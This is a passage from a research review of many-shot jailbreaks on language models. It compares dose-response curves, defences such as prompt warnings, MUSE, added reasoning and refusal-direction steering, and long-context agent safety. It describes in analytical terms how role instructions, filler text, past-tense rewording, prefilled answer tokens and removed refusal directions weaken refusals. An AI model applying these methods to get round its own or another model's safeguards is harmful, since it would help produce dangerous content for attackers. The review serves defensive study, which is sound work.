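Their choice of training prompts may also have contributed. Every attack in their data had at least 8 shots and ended in a recovery, so the model could have learned to treat a long run of bad answers as a reason to refuse. More shots would then make the attack easier to recognise, which would explain why some slopes became positive. Anil and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless shots and used as few as one shot, so the number of bad answers would have been a less useful signal.

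The models also differed. The small Llama model may have had trouble with unfamiliar labels, which could have made it easier to protect. Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one long-context model on attacks of up to 10 or up to 50 shots, with and without made-up labels, and testing every copy on attacks of several hundred shots.

Research from 2026 has not settled whether safety training changes the starting point or the slope, and there appear to be no published slopes for any new training method. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares two defences that train a model on harmful multi-turn conversations. MTSA uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, and MUSE uses direct preference optimisation. The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B against 32-shot attacks, and their over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless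 prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 9.0% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | not reported |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 28.0% |

MUSE more than halved the attack's success but tripled over-refusal, while Ackerman and Panickssery's training did not triple it. Results at a single dose can't show whether either method shifted the curve or made it less steep. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently, including the 63.5% baseline.

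*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes something closer to training on recoveries. Once a model has begun a harmful answer, it tends to continue it. The method searches for the point in an answer where the model is most likely to keep complying, then trains it to return to a refusal from there. The model therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained theirs to recover from a fake assistant's. Many-shot curves for a model trained this way would be worth plotting.

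### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also try to weaken an attack without retraining the model, by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues compared two such defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. The first put 20 examples of the model refusing harmful requests before the attack. The second put a warning that the question might be a trick both before and after the attack.

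At 205 shots, the refusal examples reduced attack success only from 61% to 54%, while the warning reduced it to 2%. The refusal examples cut the odds of success by a factor of about 1.3, and the warning by a factor of about 77. The pattern was similar with shorter attacks. In the 2026 comparison, ten refusal examples also had little effect, lowering attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 55.0%.

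The weakness of refusal examples fits the Bayesian account, in which 205 pieces of evidence for the harmful pattern far outweigh 20 for the safe one. To offset longer attacks, the developer would have to add more refusals, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical. Position probably mattered too, since Dai and Patel found that the examples nearest the final request have the most influence. The refusals came at the very beginning of the prompt, while part of the warning came right at the end.

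The warning kept attack success close to zero at every length, so the results don't show whether it raised the intercept or flattened the slope. NLL measurements could have shown this. Anil and colleagues also did not test whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests, and the attacker in their experiment did not try to counter the warning. The 2% success rate is encouraging, but it may be higher against an attacker who knows about the defence.

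### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without changing their weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks. They varied the length of the attack and how much computation the model spent on reasoning, and did not train the models to resist any of the attacks.

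In the main many-shot experiment, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with examples of wrong answers, such as always answering 42 or adding 1 to the correct result. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, success first rose with more reasoning, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern.

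More reasoning increased the number of shots an attack needed. Zaremba and colleagues did not fit slopes, so this result could come from either a higher intercept or a flatter slope. Attacks on this task are also easier to resist than most harmful requests, because the instructions were explicit and the model could check its answer.

On actual misuse requests, many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rewording the requests in the past tense raised this to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning gave no clear protection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a general answer about how people once did something may not break any rule. This is plausible, and would mean that some of the measured successes were not real. But it also means the experiment provides little evidence that reasoning helps a model refuse after a long attack.

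The tests with human attackers were more favourable. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were all about the same, at 15.6 to 16.8, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models, forcing each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing, rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusal of plain harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70% at every length. No adversarial context preceded these requests,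 so the refusal rates show how reasoning affects the starting point of a dose-response curve but not how it affects the slope.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps more when the attack resembles what the model saw in training, so already robust models gain the most. This could explain such mixed results. If it applies to many-shot attacks, reasoning should help less as the context becomes longer and stranger, unless safety training has covered long attacks too. Reasoning would then supplement the kind of training Ackerman and Panickssery tried, but could not replace it.

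Longer reasoning also creates risks. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer. A model may work through harmful details before it decides to refuse, which matters if the user can read them. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined a prompt of this kind with 64 shots and found that o1-mini was much more vulnerable than o1-preview. They point out that a developer could monitor for this attack because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

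## Curves that rise, fall and rise again

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding harmful examples often made a model safer, which contradicts both the power law and the sigmoid. Under some instructions, attack success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell close to zero, and then jumped near the maximum length of 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. The results in their appendix only partly support this conclusion, because content also had large effects and only one of the six main models clearly went through all three phases.

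### Which models showed the pattern

The six models were versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues took harmful requests from public datasets and discarded any that models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o answered with no examples in the prompt, which left 50. In the main test, they placed up to 512 harmful examples, each about 250 tokens long, before the request.

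Each prompt opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, an instruction giving the model a role in which its restrictions did not apply, or a well-known jailbreak. The table shows success rates with the role instruction.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 21% | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 79% | 70% | 45% | 57% | 28% | 0% | 14% |
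| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 5% | 26% | 23% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 14% | 36% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 47% | 49% | 34% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 85% |

With 50 requests, each request accounts for 2 percentage points, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The changes for Llama-3.1-70B are far too large to be chance. The curve for Qwen2.5-7B has a similar jump at the end, but its early peak amounts to only about five extra requests. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B clearly rose and fell, then rose again by seven requests. The rates for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.2-3B rose and fell with no convincing rebound, and the peak for Llama-3.1-8B is too small to establish any shape.

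With the ordinary instruction, the early peak disappeared. No model complied with more than 2% of requests at up to 64 shots. At 512 shots, compliance reached 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, but at most 4% on the other three. With the well-known jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93% at 2 shots to zero at 16, while Qwen2.5-7B complied with 97% of requests with no examples. The early rise and fall therefore seems to need a second jailbreak in the prompt, in addition to the many-shot examples.

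The variation Kim and colleagues report across the five random example orders in their main experiment looks too small. For Llama-3.1-70B with a single harmful example, the standard deviation across runs was about 3 points. In another experiment, they filled the context by repeating one example, apparently a different one in each run, and the standard deviation at one shot was 31 points. If shuffling had changed which example came first, the two figures would be similar. The runs in the main experiment may have shared most of their examples at low doses, in which case the error bars understate how much the curve depends on particular examples. Individual examples could also explain some smaller bumps, such as Qwen2.5-14B's fall to 29% at 8 shots and return to 57% at 16.

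### Length against content

The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B responded to Kim's three sets of harmful examples, which each fill 128,000 tokens but contain different numbers of shots. The prompts again opened with the role instruction.

| Approximate length | Long examples (128 in full set) | Medium examples (512) | Short examples (2,048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 61% | 4% | 62% |
| 8,000 tokens | 6% | 2% | 68% |
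| 64,000 tokens | 3% | 4% | 31% |
| 128,000 tokens | 88% | 85% | 80% |

At the full length, a sixteenfold difference in the number of examples hardly mattered, but at 8,000 tokens the attack succeeded 2% of the time with 32 medium examples and 68% with 128 short ones. Kim and colleagues say that the density of examples changes only the point at which the fall begins. That seems to understate the effect, because with short examples this model never went back to refusing nearly everything beyond 16 shots.

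They also replaced the harmful examples with other material. The next table compares success at 128,000 tokens for the two models with the strongest rebound.

| Material before the request | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 87% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 50% | 68% |
| Varied harmless examples | 71% | 33% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% | 79% |
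| One harmless example, repeated | 8% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 95% |
| Ordinary essays | 68% | 15% |

The numbers in each column vary too much for length alone to have caused the rebound. They run from 4% to 87% on one model and from 15% to 95% on the other, and the two models react to different material. Essays worked well on Qwen2.5-7B and badly on Llama-3.1-70B, while meaningless prose did the reverse. A very long context still seems to have been necessary for the rebound on both models.

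At lower doses, harmless material often worked better than harmful examples. Eight harmless examples gave a success rate of 90% on Llama-3.1-70B, while eight harmful ones gave 4%. About 8,000 tokens of essays gave 91%, compared with 2% for harmful examples of the same total length. Kim and colleagues infer that filters that check for harmful text in the prompt would miss such attacks. This holds for the filler, but all these prompts also contained the role instruction, which a filter could check for.

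### Whether varied examples matter

Anil and colleagues had found that examples from many topics worked on requests where examples from one unrelated topic failed, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage to mixing topics. On Llama-3.1-70B, full-length sets on a single topic succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 85% for the mixed set.

The two experiments measured somewhat different things. Anil and colleagues deliberately chose examples that did not match the request, while Kim and colleagues averaged over all 50 requests, whether or not they matched the examples' topic. The role instruction Kim and colleagues used could also have made variety unnecessary. If varied examples help because they let a model infer that the assistant answers harmful requests in general, they would add little to an instruction that already states this.

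Another cause, Kim and colleagues suggest, is that their examples came mostly from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no harmlessness training. Developers may already have trained their models on the public examples. The models differed too, since Claude 2.0 came out before anyone had published this attack. For some of Kim's models, success was close to zero at middle doses, and a rate that low cannot show whether one set of examples brought the model closer to complying than another, though NLL might have shown a difference.

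Topic also mattered in Kim's data. At 256 shots, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 32% of requests after examples about crime and with all of them after examples about privacy. At the full length, it refused every request after examples on any of the six topics, so its compliance fell to zero instead of rebounding. In the more recent tests on GPT-5.4, variety clearly helped the attack.

The evidence on harmless examples also conflicts. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* treats them as evidence against the harmful pattern, and Dai and Patel found that harmless examples slightly lowered compliance on Llama-3.1-8B. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a safe example. In the posterior-reweighting account, a safe example can be a refusal, which clearly supports refusing. Kim's harmless examples showed an assistant answering ordinary questions, and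 an answer to a translation question is weak evidence about how the assistant treats requests for weapons.

### Why success falls at middle doses

One explanation is that the model learns to recognise the attack. A few harmful examples make it more likely to comply, but a longer run looks like a many-shot jailbreak and triggers a second process that restores refusal. This is plausible for Llama because Meta trained it to respond safely to such prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on conversations in which a safe response follows unsafe examples, and reports that this largely neutralised attacks of up to 256 shots.

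Kim's results for Llama-3.1-70B with medium examples fit this account well. Success stayed at about 4% or below from 8 to 256 shots, then reached 85% at 512. The sharp contrast between eight harmful examples and eight harmless ones also suggests that the harmful content itself triggered refusals. Kim and colleagues also found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but worse after instruction tuning. The protection was incomplete, however, since Llama-3.1-70B still complied with 54% of requests when given 256 short examples and the role instruction.

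Recognition of harmful examples can't explain the whole fall, because success also fell with harmless examples, though it took more of them. On Llama-3.1-70B, success fell from 90% at 8 harmless examples to 33% at 64 and zero at 256. On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell to zero by 256 examples of either kind.

A simpler possibility is that the role instruction, which comes at the start of the prompt, loses influence as added examples push it further from the request. This would explain why the early peak vanished with the ordinary instruction and why any filler eventually brought refusals back. It does not explain why the role instruction had so little effect on Llama-3.1-70B without filler. Perhaps safety training mainly covered such instructions when a harmful request immediately followed, so a little text in between helped the attacker and a lot did not. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy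 to do. Moving the instruction next to the request should remove most of the fall if distance is the cause, but make less difference if the model recognises harmful examples.

Both explanations involve more than the gradual accumulation of evidence in the Bayesian account or the steady drift away from refusal in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. The posterior-reweighting researchers found that two groups described the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four did. This supports their picture of one safe and one harmful mode, but the curve can still fall with two modes if later examples favour the safe one. Kim's data contradict the assumption that every harmful example favours the harmful mode.

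The choice of requests may also matter. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the same Llama-3.1-8B model responded inappropriately to nearly half of one set of requests at 48 shots, while Kim's rates around that dose were zero. Kim kept only requests that the models reliably refused, so every curve with the ordinary instruction had to start near zero. The difference may also come from the speaker labels. Kim's prompt template uses plain-text labels for the user and assistant, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found that unfamiliar labels almost eliminated the attack on this model.

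### Why success jumps near the maximum length

Refusal might decay at context lengths that safety training never covered while the model can still do ordinary tasks, which would give an attacker a capable model without its safeguards. Or the model might suffer a general loss of ability, including the ability to notice that a request is harmful, in which case its answers may be useless.

Scores on a test of long-context ability are more consistent with a general loss of ability. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on synthetic tasks in which they have to find facts, follow chains of references, or count words in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The table compares its scores for the Llama models, and the scores for the Qwen models from the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), with Kim's success rates for 512 medium examples with the role instruction.

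| Model | Ability at 64,000 tokens | Ability at 128,000 tokens | Attack success at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 | 55.1 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 66.6 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 77.0 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 | 78.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.0 | 88.4 | 4% |

The two models with the large rebound also lost the most ability between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B dropped even more steeply on the counting tasks, where *RULER* reports scores of 97.1 at 32,000 tokens and 39.8 at 128,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4 at 128,000 tokens and showed no comparable rebound. In Kim's tests, the attack success rate against it with harmful examples peaked at 46% at a low dose and was 31% at 512 shots.

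The match is striking, but it is based on a handful of models and doesn't explain the effects of content. Qwen2.5-7B complied after 128,000 tokens of varied examples but hardly ever after the same amount of one repeated example. The Qwen scores also come from a setup with two methods for extending the context window. Kim and colleagues mention using only one, so their models may have handled long prompts less well than the table suggests.

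A model that has lost ability may ramble without refusing. The judge could count such a response as a successful attack, because it was told that accepting a request probably meant harm. It is therefore unclear how many of the late successes contained anything an attacker could use.

### Agents and long documents

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, ran the comparison that Kim's experiment lacks. They tested four agents, which are models that act through tools, on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, mostly random tokens placed after the task description. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools. The researchers used the simplest version of each of its 44 public tasks and ran each one at least three times.

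Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew longer, but it did not become more useful to an attacker. Its refusal rate fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens (the paper is inconsistent about the final figure). Over the same range, its score on harmful tasks dropped and its score on harmless tasks fell to zero. Without the harmless tasks as a control, the drop in refusals could be mistaken for a collapse of safety.

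GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate instead rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, a change well beyond the sampling error for 44 tasks. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, so the increase in refusals isn't clear evidence of improved safety. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often while its abilities kept falling. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals.

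The more capable models were steadier. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks, though its refusals jumped as it approached its maximum length. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, but the researchers stopped running harmless tasks on it at 10,000 tokens because of the cost. The researchers accessed the models through commercial services, so separate safety filters may have affected some results.

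The random padding in these results was unrelated to the task, whereas the documents people give a model usually relate to their request. Hadeliya and colleagues also tried padding from Wikipedia articles on each task's topic, and GPT-4.1-nano scored higher on harmful tasks with it than with random tokens. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 potentially harmful instructions written to go with long documents, which averaged about 5,400 words. All 16 models gave safe responses less often with the document than without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 74% to 13%. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a long-document case counted as safe only if the model responded safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. If the two outcomes were independent and the document had no effect, this scoring rule alone would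 lower a rate of 74% to 55%.

A smaller test on 400 cases compared random words, unrelated documents and relevant documents of equal length. The relevant documents produced the lowest safety rates on all four models tested, so content mattered even without examples or a jailbreak instruction. Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the documents in 200 cases. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Neither curve reverses direction, but the documents were far too short to reach the lengths at which Kim's models rebounded.

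### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition to Kim's experiment would be a set of harmless requests, about as difficult as the harmful ones, placed after the same contexts at every length, because the four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Harmless requests at middle doses | Harmless requests near the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the attack | Mostly answered well, unless the model becomes suspicious of everything | No prediction |
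| Refusal decays with length | No prediction | Answered well |
| The model loses general ability | Answered badly if this causes the dip | Answered badly |
| The judge misclassifies responses | Depends on the judge | Human graders disagree with the judge |

RULER scores are a poor substitute for this control, because a model may fail to count words across 128,000 tokens and still answer a short question at the end. The harmless requests should be tested after harmful filler and after harmless filler, since a model that recognises an attack might refuse everything after it. Human graders should also check the responses.

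*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) counts every response that does not fulfil the harmful aim as safe, so incoherent answers would make a model look safer, whereas with Kim's judge they could make it look less safe. The study's design could also help test whether models recognise harmful requests. It compares openly stated requests with ones that a model has to piece together from fragments in the context, across 15 models and at up to 64,000 tokens. If a model fails to refuse only the fragmented requests, it has probably not noticed the harm, but if it fails to refuse the open ones too, length may have weakened refusal itself.

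Finally, researchers could run Kim's test on two versions of the same model with different context windows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which its developers adapted for contexts of up to a million tokens, scores 84.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 55.1 for the ordinary version. If the rebound comes from reaching the end of the usable window, the adapted version should keep refusing at 128,000 tokens and fail only at some greater length. If refusal decays after a certain number of tokens, both should fail at about the same point. Using new requests and a truly different set of examples for each run would also show whether the smaller peaks and dips are real.

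## How context moves refusal inside the model

The curves so far show how a model behaves at each dose, but more than one internal process could produce the same curve. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token and passes from layer to layer. If refusal corresponds to a recognisable pattern in these numbers, researchers can check whether adversarial context weakens the pattern gradually, disrupts it suddenly or leaves it unchanged.

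### From one refusal direction to several

The best-known candidate for such a pattern is the refusal direction described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). It is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, much like the persona directions of Bigelow and colleagues. Removing it from the activations at every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the effect holds in newer models, where removing each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models tested.

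Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found different directions for different kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed directions for eleven kinds, including refusals of requests for hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means two directions coincide, 0 means they are perpendicular), while those for hate speech and incomplete requests had only 0.42. Repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal agreed at above 0.95, so sampling error can't explain the gap. This makes dose-response curves harder to interpret than if context could only push the activations up or down a single axis.

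### Steering strength as a dose

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's activations at increasing strength and measured refusal on 100 requests the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones. The table gives the range for the seven safety-related directions and for the other four.

| Steering strength | Harmful refused, safety directions | Harmful refused, others | Harmless refused, safety directions | Harmless refused, others |
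|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 89–95% | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 91–96% | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 94–100% | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

Refusal and over-refusal both rise with steering strength. Since Gemma already refuses nearly all the harmful requests at strength 10, stronger steering mostly adds refusals of harmless ones. Over-refusal rises steeply along the safety directions and more gradually along the others, but every direction eventually makes the model refuse almost everything. The style of refusal differs between directions. Gemma always cited its own limitations when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, whereas most of the safety directions made it talk about harm.

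The same mechanism could explain the slower rise. The published cosine similarities between the two groups of directions average about 0.4, so a push along a non-safety direction moves the activations about 0.4 times as far along a typical safety direction. This weaker push along the safety direction would give roughly the same curve, stretched to the right.

The lowest part of the curve is harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues chose their prompts so that unsteered Gemma refused exactly half of the harmless ones, yet at steering strength 10 it refused only 20% to 29% of them. Weak steering may have made the model more discerning. Alternatively, Gemma may have refused some of the selected prompts only by chance, in which case the rate would fall on a second run even without steering.

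Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. After the researchers removed one safety direction, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety requests it had previously refused, but at most 15% of the safety-related ones. In a separate test on a pooled set of requests, removing any one of the eleven directions cancelled at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a different selection of prompts cancelled 81%. A model may therefore have many routes to refusal and still refuse after losing any one of them. If so, adversarial context, which has to take refusal away, could produce different curves for different kinds of request.

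### A direction that comes from the prompt

Steering shows what a researcher can do to a model, but context may not work the same way. In November 2026, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita connected the two in *Which Words a Model Fears*, an experiment on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They appended either a word associated with harm or a neutral word to the same prompts and recorded how the activations differed just before the answer began. The average difference gave each model its own direction, and the length of that difference served as one unit of dose.

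Subtracting 1.5 units from the activations lowered refusal of prompts with a harm word by 9 to 28 percentage points, undoing 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. Adding 1.5 units to prompts without the word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. In all eight models, half the dose had a smaller effect in the same direction, so refusal changed monotonically with dose.

Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. That might be too weak a test, because a model may be less sensitive to a random push. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the model's own direction did, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The random direction needed 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose to match, and it still removed less refusal in every model. But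 on the two largest models, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, it removed about half as much as the model's own direction. A large enough disturbance of any kind may therefore weaken refusal somewhat, which could contribute when refusals disappear near the end of a very long context.

The researchers tested steering doses from −3 to +1.5 on Qwen3.5-4B. At −3, refusal of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 88.6% to 67.1%, while refusal of toxic prompts fell only from 98.6% to 94.5%. The two falls are nearly equal in log odds, at 1.3 and 1.4. Refusal of toxic prompts looks far sturdier in percentages because it started closer to 100%. The similar falls in log odds fit the joint model of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds. However, the log odds of an average over many prompts are only a rough guide to the effect on each prompt.

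### Drift under harmful examples

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. They plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions from harmful and harmless prompts without examples, so the plot's axes mainly reflect the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

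In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the request started in the harmful region with one example. It moved progressively towards the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and at 16 it formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The same ordered movement in two models is good evidence that each addition changes how the model represents the request, even though the request's wording stays the same.

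The map is weaker evidence about refusal, because it keeps only two dimensions out of thousands and Chen and colleagues did not measure how far the request moved along a refusal direction like Arditi's. They also show no comparison with harmless examples of the same length, and any long text before a request might move it away from where isolated harmful prompts lie.

The behavioural results don't match the drift well either. The map stops at 16 examples, while the published attack success rates run from 32 to 256. By 16 examples, Qwen's representation of the request already looked harmless, yet at 32 the attack on Qwen succeeded only 22.0% of the time, or 39.5% according to the paper's main table. A request can apparently look harmless on the map and still not get a harmful answer. On Llama, success peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. If the drift kept accumulating, success would be expected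 to keep rising, or at least to level off at its maximum.

### Whether the examples act like fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example changes the model's weights slightly, making that example's answer more likely. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under some simplifications, a transformer that reads examples in its prompt computes something similar to such an update, but the effect lasts only for that prompt. If this interpretation is right, reading N harmful examples would move the representation of the final request in roughly the same way as training on them would.

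Let g_i be the shift in the request's representation that a small training step on example i would cause. Apart from notation, the approximation in the paper is

shift ≈ (η/N) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N)

where η is an effective learning rate. The paper presents this as an explanation of why attacks strengthen with more examples, but the division by N turns the sum into an average. If the examples are similar and each contributes about the same g, the sum is N × g and the shift is η × g, whether there are 2 examples or 200. A larger N makes the average steadier from one random set of examples to another. It doesn't make the shift any bigger.

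The formula predicts growth if η rises in proportion to N, because this cancels the division by N. But the approximation holds only for small changes. The main term would then grow with N and the leading error with N², so the error relative to the main term would be 16 times as large at 256 examples as at 16, and the approximation would be least accurate at the doses the attacks use. Chen and colleagues also give a formula that updates the model's effective weights token by token, with attention setting the size of each step. This formula could in principle produce growth, but they do not derive a dose-response curve from it.

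A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same N examples and compare the resulting shift with the drift, in both direction and size. The paper does not report one. Actual fine-tuning produces a steep curve. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, on 100 harmful examples. Attack success rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A sigmoid would fit this curve, as it fits many-shot curves, but many unrelated processes also produce sigmoids.

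### One safe example at the end

The fine-tuning account led Chen and colleagues to a defence. If harmful examples pull the representation one way, an example of a refusal should pull it back, so they appended the same refusal example after every user request. Attack success on HarmBench requests fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The main table labels these as results for 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere the paper gives the same undefended rates for 64 examples on Llama and 256 on Qwen. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success started at only about 10% and fell to between 4% and 5%. The defence still worked against as many as 256 harmful examples, and over-refusal on XSTest rose by less than half a percentage point on the two open models. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

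These results are impressive for a defence that adds only one safe example, but they are hard to reconcile with the theory behind the defence. If the updates simply added up, the example would work equally well anywhere in the prompt. But on Llama, attack success was 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. One safe example would also need to have as large an effect as 256 harmful ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal causes an unusually large update, but they don't measure its size.

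A more basic problem is that the paper's account of the defence requires an example placed after the request to change the activations at the request. This is impossible in models like Llama and Qwen, where each token can draw only on tokens before it. The example can only affect what the model computes later, when it starts to answer. The defence probably works because text near the end of a prompt has a large influence on how the answer begins, which would also fit Dai and Patel's finding that harmful examples work best when they are close to the request. The model seems unlikely to be simply copying the appended refusal, because it would then refuse harmless requests as well, and its score on school mathematics problems would not have stayed at about 78%.

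### Tokens already written

If the start of the answer matters so much, the effect should show up in a curve that varies how much of a harmful answer is already written. The dose is the number of tokens of that answer placed at the beginning of the model's reply before the model starts writing. Qi and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 330 harmful instructions. The second row is for a copy of the model that they trained to return to a refusal from partway through a harmful answer.

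| Model | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After deeper training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

With no tokens written, success on the original model was close to zero. The first five tokens therefore account for about three-quarters of the total rise, and the last twenty for less than one point. Because the dose here is a position in the answer, the curve shows where in the answer refusal is decided, which a curve over the number of shots can't show. A steep early rise means that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

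The base model, Llama-2-7B without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. The chat model was already most of the way to that rate at 40 tokens, so its plateau at 57% is doubtful evidence that some refusals survive deeper into the answer.

Qi and colleagues checked this by comparing the predictions of the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of a harmful answer. For both models, the KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which they call shallow safety alignment. In another test, they gave the base models the opening words of a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% on Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% on Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training has little to add beyond the opening.

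This suggests another reading of Anthropic's training experiments, in which Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the intercept of the many-shot curve but hardly changed its slope. The rise could have come entirely from the first few tokens of the harmful answers. NLL is summed over an answer's tokens, so training that makes only the opening less likely raises the total, even if the later tokens are unaffected. Plotting NLL against the number of shots separately for early and late tokens would show whether this happened.

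### Newer models and deeper training

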